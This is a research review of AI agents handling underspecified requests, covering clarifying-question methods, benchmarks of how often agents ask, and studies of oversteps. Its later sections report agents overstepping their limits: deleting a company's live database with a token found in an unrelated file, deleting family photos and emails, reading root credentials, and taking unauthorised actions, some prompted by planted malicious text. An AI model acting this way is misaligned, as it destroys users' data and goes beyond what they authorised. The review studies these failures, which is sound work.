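REVOIR calculates the value of questions during the conversation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to ask valuable questions without doing this calculation each time. Such training is difficult because nobody usually knows what a request left out. They therefore started with complete specifications and removed details themselves, so they knew what was missing.

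Their task was image generation. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into separate details, such as the colour of a car or the position of a cat. The system hides between 1 and 15 of them, and the model rewrites the rest as a natural request. The assistant in training sees only this request. It questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. Finally, the assistant writes its own description of the image, and its reward is

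reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request. Training strengthens what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens what it did in the others. If most attempts guess a detail correctly without asking, training strengthens that guess only slightly.

The training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. When a simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%.

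It was less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking. When the trained models chose how many questions to ask, they usually asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number. This is understandable, because the number of questions was fixed during training, so the models never had to decide whether another was worthwhile. Training with simulated users who might lose patience at any point did not help, even in tests with impatient users.

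The researchers then ran a preregistered study (they published their plan before collecting data) with 76 people and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person did three sessions with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
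|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Total words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained model, although its questions were about 21 words longer. The last row compares the image generated after the questions with one generated from the original request, on a scale where identical images score 1. The gain nearly doubled but remained small, and the study didn't measure whether people preferred the results.

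This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the participants had an unusually easy job. They could look at the photograph whenever a question came up, while someone planning a holiday has nothing similar to consult. The reward also weighted every hidden detail equally, though some matter much more to a user than others.

CLEAT, the system that Huang and colleagues built, bases its reward on the result of the task. An agent may ask a question and then succeed, but it might have succeeded anyway. CLEAT therefore runs several continuations from the same point in a conversation. In some, the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The difference in average results is the value of the question for that agent:

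value of question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

In the standard formula, information never has negative value before subtracting the burden of asking, because an ideal agent can ignore it. CLEAT's measure can be negative, since a real agent may misunderstand an answer or use it badly. The measure also changes as the agent learns, so Huang and colleagues train the agent together with a small controller that predicts the value of each question, and they keep giving the controller new comparisons.

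With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after the start of training, scores fell by 1 to 7 points. When they used information gain to choose which questions to explore, the agent did worse on airline and telecom tasks than with no guidance. But CLEAT can ask only about items on a fixed list, and training needs many continuations of the same conversation, which would be hard to get from real users.

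### Asking the user or looking it up

An agent should look up much of what it doesn't know instead of asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 events in simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89.1% concerned information about the outside world, such as a booking record or an airline rule. The other 10.9% concerned something on the user's side. The proportion would probably differ for a personal assistant, since a customer-service agent has a database and a rulebook to consult.

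In one of their examples, a customer wants to move to a later flight. The agent should look up the ticket number itself, because asking for it wastes the customer's time. But it should ask what "later" means, because it will book the wrong flight if it relies only on what it can look up. It should then check which flights the customer can take.

Li and colleagues' system, PROUR, separates the two kinds of uncertainty before every step. It samples several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates the probabilities of the agent's next actions under each. If H is the entropy of a set of probabilities, then

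world-side uncertainty = average of H(actions under each interpretation)

user-side uncertainty = H(average of the action probabilities) − world-side uncertainty

Suppose the owner says "Delete the old backup", and half of the sampled interpretations take this to mean file A and half file B. Under each interpretation the next action is certain, so the world-side uncertainty is 0. Averaged over the interpretations, each file has a probability of 1/2 of being the one to delete. The user-side uncertainty is therefore 1 bit, so the agent should ask which file the owner meant.

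Now suppose the owner says "Delete the backup from the laptop I sold", and the agent doesn't know whether that backup is file A or file B. All the interpretations agree on the goal, but under each one the agent is equally likely to delete A or B. The user-side uncertainty is 0 and the world-side uncertainty is 1 bit, so the agent should look inside the files rather than ask the owner.

PROUR asks the user a question when user-side uncertainty is above a threshold. If it isn't, but world-side uncertainty is above a second threshold, PROUR checks the world. Otherwise, it acts. A small model writes the questions and look-up requests. It is trained on how much each question and its answer raise the probability of the user's true goal or the correct next action.

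With Qwen3-8B as the agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of retail and airline tasks. The best earlier method completed 23.6%, and the agent alone completed 17.4%. A version of PROUR that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check the world completed 22.9%. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. Knowing where to look for information helps, but even the stronger agent failed more than half the tasks.

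PROUR measures disagreement about actions, so an agent using it wouldn't ask about a favourite airline if every answer led to the same booking. But PROUR doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, so the agent would ask about renaming a file as readily as about deleting one.

It also asks first whenever the user's goal is unclear, on the grounds that what to look up may depend on the answer. That can be the wrong order, because a look-up may also reveal the goal. Suppose looking around the folder takes almost no effort and has an even chance of revealing which backup the owner means. With the original payoffs, and 0.4 subtracted for asking a question, asking immediately is worth 0.60. Looking first and asking only if necessary is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.60 = 0.80. The value-of-information formula applies to both look-ups and questions, with a different amount subtracted for each.

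### What a question costs the user

None of these methods can measure how much of a burden an interruption is to a particular person. Dong and colleagues set a fixed penalty per question. REVOIR penalized messages above a word limit in one test and applied a penalty of 0.0005 per question in the other. In the backup example, a question is worth asking if its penalty is 0.44 but not if it is 0.46, and nobody can compare an interruption with losing a file that precisely. The burden also depends on whether the owner is at the computer or asleep.

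Some researchers represent the burden of asking as lost patience. The benchmark *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) simulates shopping with miscommunication and changing wishes. One set of instructions tells the agent that every question uses up some of the shopper's patience and a refused purchase uses up twice as much. The agent should ask before a purchase if the shopper's wishes are unclear. If it is confident, it should show a product, since the shopper's reaction will reveal any mistake.

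People's patience for clarifying questions doesn't seem to be fixed. Pranav M R and colleagues assumed that simulated users would become more likely to stop as the questions continued. To their surprise, real participants stopped sooner when the questions were better. The researchers suggest that people continue until they feel they have communicated enough.

Questions can also have a drawback that users don't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before making a recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a rent limit.

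People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, after answering a question about apartment viewings, they might overlook a viewing at an impossible time because the recommendation matched the preference they had just stated.

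The recommendations that followed questions also fitted people's preferences better, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions or the better fit made people less careful. Either way, an agent that asks should not count on the user to catch its remaining mistakes, because an owner who has just typed "A" may not check that the agent deleted A.

### Users who do not know what they want

The formula gives a question zero value of information if the user can't answer it, because a reply of "I don't know" under every reading leaves the agent's belief unchanged. But REVOIR simulates replies by giving a language model one possible intent and having it answer accordingly, which assumes that users know their own intent.

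Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often haven't yet formed the preference they're asked about. Someone buying hiking boots can state a budget if asked, but may need to see some boots before knowing which style they like, and may need an explanation of tread depth before they can have any opinion on it.

Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and each needed help with at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation in 75%. Participants needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features to offer help with.

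Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who start with only a few preferences and form others when the agent gives the right kind of help. At the end, the shopper chooses from five recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. After five turns with these shoppers, agent and shopper together found it only 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models tested exceeded 56%. Shoppers often couldn't recognise the right item even when it was recommended, because the agent had not taught them enough to tell it apart from the others.

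*DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes the same problem in creative work. A user wants a poem about an animal, reads a draft about a dog and realises that the animal should be a pet. If the assistant then asks "What type of pet?", the user can't answer, because they haven't thought of a cat yet. A draft about a cat would help more than the question.

An agent can also consider showing examples, drafts or explanations, and estimate the value of each as it would for a question. This approach still assumes that the user already has a preference. That is true in the shopping benchmark, where every simulated user has a particular item in mind. Real preferences may partly depend on which examples the agent shows, in which case the agent is helping to create the goal it is trying to learn.

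## How often current agents notice missing information and ask

An agent can weigh the value of a question only after noticing that something is missing. Researchers test whether an agent notices by removing information from a complete task and watching what the agent does. An agent that fails may have missed the gap, asked a poor question, or not used a good answer.

### Noticing the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary without the important details. The agent received either the full report or the summary, and ideally it would ask questions only when given the summary.

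The researchers tried neutral, moderate and strong prompts. In the neutral one, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong one, they told it that its success depended on having all the relevant details. Each cell below gives the percentages for the three prompts in that order. Guessing would give the right decision half the time.

| Model | Right decision | Didn't ask about a summary | Asked about a full report |
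|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 / 74 / 89 | 44 / 42 / 18 | 8 / 10 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 / 84 / 76 | 81 / 9 / 10 | 0 / 24 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 / 57 / 63 | 97 / 90 / 66 | 0 / 2 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 57 / 51 | 31 / 83 / 94 | 30 / 8 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 / 47 / 52 | 57 / 9 / 6 | 46 / 95 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 / 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, almost never asked questions unless a prompt mentioned asking them. Encouraging questions made Llama ask about nearly everything but made DeepSeek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Only Sonnet 4 became better at telling incomplete reports from complete ones without also asking more unnecessary questions.

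Wen and colleagues tested whether three agents that search the literature and write reports showed signs of noticing missing information. They removed the scope, technical terms and stated preferences from research questions, separately and together, and didn't tell the agents that anything might be missing. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no awareness of a gap.

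When all three kinds of detail were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, stated an assumption in 8–33%, and showed no awareness that anything was missing in 55–74%. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 2% of runs. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 also asked in less than 2%.

With all three kinds of detail removed, reports scored 26–65% lower on meeting the original need. But for the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A reader could therefore receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

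Reports that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of the missing information, though this doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook milder gaps, which they can fill with a plausible guess, and notice those where the user's meaning is harder to infer.

### Signals inside the model

An agent may detect missing information internally even when its output gives no sign of it. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for this in six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, to predict whether the prompt contained enough information to answer.

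The probe's score is how often it ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so guessing would score 0.5. When trained on one set of arithmetic problems and tested on another, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.97. When trained on one set of questions about written passages and tested on another, it scored 0.77 to 0.90.

The models often answered anyway. Four of the six also took part in conversations where a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. Without special instructions, they answered before they had enough information in 92–99% of these conversations.

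The probes trained on single questions mostly failed in conversations. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a program that looked only at which words the user had typed scored 0.91. The models' internal states therefore contained a signal that information was missing, but this doesn't show that the signal reflected anything more than the user's choice of words.

### How often agents ask

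*LHAW* measured asking on 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. A language model marked the pieces of information in each complete task as one of four kinds: the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file or database, or the context needed to understand the request. The system then deleted one or two pieces, and agents attempted the result several times. The researchers sorted the gaps by what happened:

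- Outcome-critical: every attempt failed.
- Divergent: some attempts succeeded, but they ended in different states.
- Benign: every attempt reached the same successful result.

They discarded deletions that merely created a different valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

In the main test, agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing information. The table shows how often each model asked, then its success rate without and with the chance to ask. A model succeeded if it solved the task in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external services, TheAgentCompany tests office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair.

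| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%: 47 → 78 | 48%: 32 → 39 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%: 46 → 72 | 18%: 32 → 37 | 12%: 69 → 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%: 42 → 74 | 87%: 34 → 40 | 81%: 69 → 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%: 39 → 71 | 79%: 29 → 35 | 11%: 79 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%: 44 → 65 | 32%: 32 → 36 | 0%: 73 → 72 |

Some of the asking rates may be too high. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, averaging 1.11 questions in the runs where it asked any. This implies that it asked in 56% of runs, not 73%. Still, these models asked far more often than the research agents, probably in part because they had a tool designed for asking questions.

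Sonnet 4.5 asked in most runs on the first two benchmarks but in only 11% of runs on software repair, where an agent can often find what it needs in the code.

Sonnet 4.5 also adjusted how often it asked to how available the user seemed. On MCP-Atlas, it asked 186 questions under the original prompt, 266 when the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. It averaged 0.99 questions per run for outcome-critical gaps with the waiting user and 0.22 for benign gaps with the busy one. Asking improved its average progress on the tasks by 23 percentage points under the original prompt but by only 17 with the executive, so some of the questions it skipped for the executive would have been useful.

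In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) report that open models asked no questions unprompted in planning problems where the user had hidden goals. This is weak evidence that models are reluctant to ask, because the prompt told them to list the user's goals in a single reply. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44–75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. Having models ask questions first greatly improved the results on some types of problem.

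### Missing goals and missing constraints

AM-Bench, the set of 48 computer tasks with blurred or missing information, shows which gaps agents ask about. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version of every task, for 20,160 runs. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and GLM-5.3, all from 2026. Companies have released stronger models since.

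A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the intended task and obeyed its original constraints, including any it had not seen. Agents received no replies to their questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. The last column is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

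| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 24.1 |
| Context blurred | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Constraint blurred | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
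| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about a blurred one. A blurred goal still suggests something to do, so an agent can pick an interpretation and carry on. *LHAW* found the same pattern. When a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, agents often made confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to recognise. "Delete the old backup" is blurred in this way, because it seems specific enough to act on.

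When tasks left out constraints, agents almost never asked about them. They finished these tasks as often as fully specified ones, but broke a constraint each time. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to create a storage bucket. It obeyed the access rules in all three runs when the instructions included them, but read a packet of root credentials in all three runs when they didn't.

The few questions agents asked about missing constraints would probably have helped. The estimated success rate is 65% among runs with such a question, but those runs account for only about 4% of the failures that complete information could have prevented.

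Agents also sometimes stop without asking for clarification. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness with the goal missing, 112 of 141 runs obeyed the constraints but left the task unfinished. The agent asked for clarification in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57, so counting every unfinished task as caution would overstate how cautious it was.

How often models asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and in 3.0% in OpenClaw. But GPT-5.6 Sol asked less in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%), so a change that makes one model ask more may make another ask less. Among the other three harnesses, the choice of model affected how often agents asked more than the choice of harness did.

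### Asking something useful

An agent that notices missing information can still waste the user's attention with unhelpful questions. In one part of *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions about the summaries. Llama asked an average of 2.6 questions, many of them too general to help, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek averaged 4.6, often about code details that the person reporting the problem couldn't be expected to know.

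The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.0, as measured by how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the task.

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. *LHAW* used a language model to judge the questions and found that GPT-5.2 asked for too much in 38% of the runs where it asked questions, while Gemini 3 Flash asked for too little in 31% of such runs. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one. Many users would prefer that to several interruptions, so some of the faults the judge counted might not bother a person.

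### Using the answer

When models could ask questions about the shortened software reports, their success rates rose by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone, but no model did as well as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of their full-report success rates, Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama reached 54%.

Sonnet 4 is much better at programming than Sonnet 3.5, but when the models could ask questions, it solved only slightly more of the problems (41.8% versus 39.6%). Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

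*Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports better results from a system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of underspecified software problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent using the same model. The system asked few questions on simple problems and more on complex ones.

This suggests that an agent working on a repair may miss gaps it could detect if that were its only task. It fits the behaviour of the small reasoning models that put extra effort into their answers rather than into deciding whether to ask.

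But better detection doesn't always lead to better results. Kamiński and colleagues used their probe to decide when a model should ask a question. They compared this with several other rules, including one with perfect information about whether essential details were still missing. The table shows the percentage of 423 conversations that ended with a correct result.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1-8B | Gemma 4-12B | Ministral 3-8B |
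|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Ask at random moments | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Ask when the probe signals a gap | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Ask whenever essential details are missing | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Ask until the user has revealed everything | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| Restate the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

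The probe was much better than chance at identifying when to ask, and for three of the four models it did almost as well as perfect knowledge of when information was missing. But Qwen did slightly worse even with perfect knowledge than with no rule for when to ask. Restating the user's messages helped Qwen and Granite more than asking at the right moments, which suggests that these two models had trouble using details they had already received. The four models are small, and a larger one such as Sonnet 4.5 may make better use of the answers.

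Whether asking questions helps also depends on the agent's environment. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents instructions with missing details, ambiguous wording or false assumptions, which lowered performance by about 40%. Asking questions helped agents that could inspect the system they were working on, such as a database, but made results worse for agents that could only send requests to an outside service and read the replies. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the extra text the model had to keep track of.

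### What deleting information cannot show

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally underspecified software reports contain more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem than their program-generated summaries do. The summaries should therefore be easier to recognise as incomplete, which makes the models' failure to do so more worrying. The summaries also leave more for the user to supply, so asking may help more than it would with real reports.

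The questions that Wen and colleagues shortened look more natural. GPT-4o correctly distinguished them from questions researchers had originally typed only 58% of the time in one attempt and 54% in another. However, only three people wrote the original questions.

The simulated users also answer at once and know every missing detail, while real users may not have decided yet.

A low asking rate is not a problem if the agent can find the missing information itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked on SWE-Bench Pro and still had the highest success rate there without asking. An agent may also fill in an important missing detail correctly from general knowledge. When Wen and colleagues replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in one question, DR Tulu's report still covered both substances and scored higher than it had with the original wording.

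A correct guess in a benchmark may come from memory. The software reports in *Ambig-SWE* come from public projects, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. In one case, Qwen 3 Coder recalled what internet standards recommend about two-digit years and correctly assumed that the summary referred to this. With a private project, relying on recall like this could lead a model to make a confident mistake.

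The labels in *LHAW* reduce this problem by showing which gaps agents could fill without help, but they depend on which models attempted the task. A gap that was outcome-critical for those models may be benign for a stronger one, which would then be right not to ask.

Success rates can also exaggerate the effect of missing information. The MCP-Atlas tasks were chosen because GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved them at least once in three attempts, so the models' success rate on the complete versions was 100% by design. In a fresh set of attempts, the models would probably have failed some of these tasks even with every detail included.

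The missing constraints in AM-Bench raise a different problem, because agents are scored on rules they never saw. Removing a rule sometimes also meant changing the tool descriptions, so the agent may have had little reason to suspect a restriction. An agent that asked about every conceivable rule would be useless, but it would be useful for an agent to question whether it should be reading root credentials.

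## When agents act on the wrong object or go too far

An agent that doesn't ask about a gap in its instructions often acts anyway. It can pick the wrong object, such as deleting backup B when the owner meant A. It can also go too far, such as emptying the whole folder to get rid of A. A test that checks only whether A is gone would count the emptied folder as a success.

### Vague instructions for running software

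Ji and colleagues built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to measure both errors. It has 69 families of tasks from the everyday running of software, such as deleting an old branch of a code project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and has one safe action. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction per family and varied its wording in three respects:

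- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name to "the old one" (four levels)
- how much damage a mistake could do, either in a contained area or on a shared or live system (two levels)

This gives 32 versions per family and 2,208 prompts in total. The 32 versions share the same files, tools and correct action, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

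After each run, a program checks what changed in the system against lists of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone. A run is a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. The percentages in the table are out of the runs in which the agent acted, and go from the clearest or safest wording to the vaguest or most dangerous. A run can count under both kinds of error.

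| What the wording varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Intended action | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Possible damage | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

An unclear target did the most harm. At the vaguest level, the description fits several objects, so an agent that acts can succeed only by luck or by finding a clue elsewhere. The low success rate is less surprising than the fact that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% with the clearest. Agents recovered more easily from vague wording about the action, because a uniquely named object often suggests what to do with it.

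Agents acted almost as often when the wording signalled greater damage. They acted 65.5% of the time in contained areas and 64.0% of the time in shared or live systems. In the backup example, the best action depended on the penalty for a wrong deletion, but these agents behaved as if the size of the penalty didn't matter. This may be partly because only the wording changed, so an agent that looked around found the same files either way.

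The paper's abstract reports that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The table shows both figures for each combination of harness and model, along with how often the agent acted and how often it stopped to ask a question.

| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped (all runs) | Overstepped (runs with an action) | Asked |
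|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |

Four of the five systems overstepped at nearly the same rate when they acted, so the differences in overstepping across all runs come mostly from how often each system acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes (36.8% of all runs) and the most oversteps, and it would have ranked first on a test that counted only finished tasks.

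Ji and colleagues also report how often agents left a task undone without causing harm, but those figures can't be right. These cases, the safe successes and the oversteps should add up to 100%, but the totals are between 115% and 121%. The other columns match the rates of acting given elsewhere in the paper.

How often agents went too far also varied with the type of system. When a task changed one self-contained object, such as a file or an entry in an issue tracker, agents went too far in 14–38% of runs, depending on the type of object. The rate was 59.8% for deploying software and directing traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. These tasks go through shared controls, so an agent told to silence one alert might edit a rule that covers many others.

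The agents ran under unfavourable conditions, with confirmation switched off and in simplified environments that lacked the records and colleagues that might identify the target in a real company. None of the three models was the strongest available when the paper appeared in July 2026. The results show what happens when nobody checks such agents' actions, but don't predict how often a company with approval steps would lose data.

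### What went wrong in real incidents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system, when it found that some login details didn't match.

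The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession. It fits the rest of the record, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

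It is a stretch for Ji and colleagues to call the incident underspecification on the grounds that the instruction didn't enforce the limit to staging. According to Crane, nobody had asked for any deletion, so no possible reading of the task included deleting the live database. The agent added that step itself and was wrong about what the command would affect. It would not have asked which volume the user meant, because it had already assumed the answer.

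The agent's standing rules raised a smaller problem of interpretation. One rule prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover a storage volume, though its purpose obviously does.

Crane wrote the account while the data was still missing, and reported that the newest backup the company could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab's article on Railway's own blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

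Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. According to Claude's diagnosis, quoted in Willison (2025), the deletion command listed three project folders and then "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. This looks like an error in writing the command. Asking what the user meant would probably not have prevented it, but showing the user the command might have.

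Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a user who gave an agent permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, using commands that bypass the trash. The user recovered the photographs because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Docker sells tools for isolating programs, so it has an interest in telling such stories, but if the account is right, the agent exceeded a clear permission.

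Another example of the risk, cited by She and colleagues, is from February 2026. An agent working on the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment deleted emails after losing the instruction to wait from its working context. The user had stated the limit, so the problem was not a gap in the request.

None of these four losses clearly came from an ambiguous instruction. Underspecification could still be a common cause of damage, because people publicise spectacular losses and seldom report small ones, such as an agent guessing wrong between two old backups. Showing that an agent misgeneralised its goal in training would take repeated tests, not a single incident.

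### Doing more than the user authorised

An agent can overstep without causing damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted some promotions. Emily has lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

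Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. They started from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and created 242 variations. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. The tools allow these actions, so only the agent's own judgement can stop it from taking them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't otherwise intervene.

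Four models ran every task in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort, giving 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. It was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing a task did not predict whether the agent had avoided unauthorised actions.

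The 19.2% covers more than failures on underspecified instructions. Every task contains something that pushes the agent towards overstepping, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish 14 kinds of pressure. Only some are gaps in the request, such as a vague limit on what to include or a phrase with two workable readings. Others include an expired instruction that still seems to apply and a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the proper route. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious text that a third party planted. The paper gives no separate rates for the 14 kinds.

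Zhang and colleagues also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. This doesn't follow, since they built all the tasks around situations in which agents had overstepped before. On the other hand, the benchmark misses any unauthorised actions that aren't on its lists.

Comparisons between matched tasks are more informative. In 87 pairs that differed in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. In 91 pairs that differed in whether overstepping would do direct harm, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits UnderSpecBench's finding that agents pay little attention to possible damage.

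More reasoning left the overall rate almost unchanged (19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high), but it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%.

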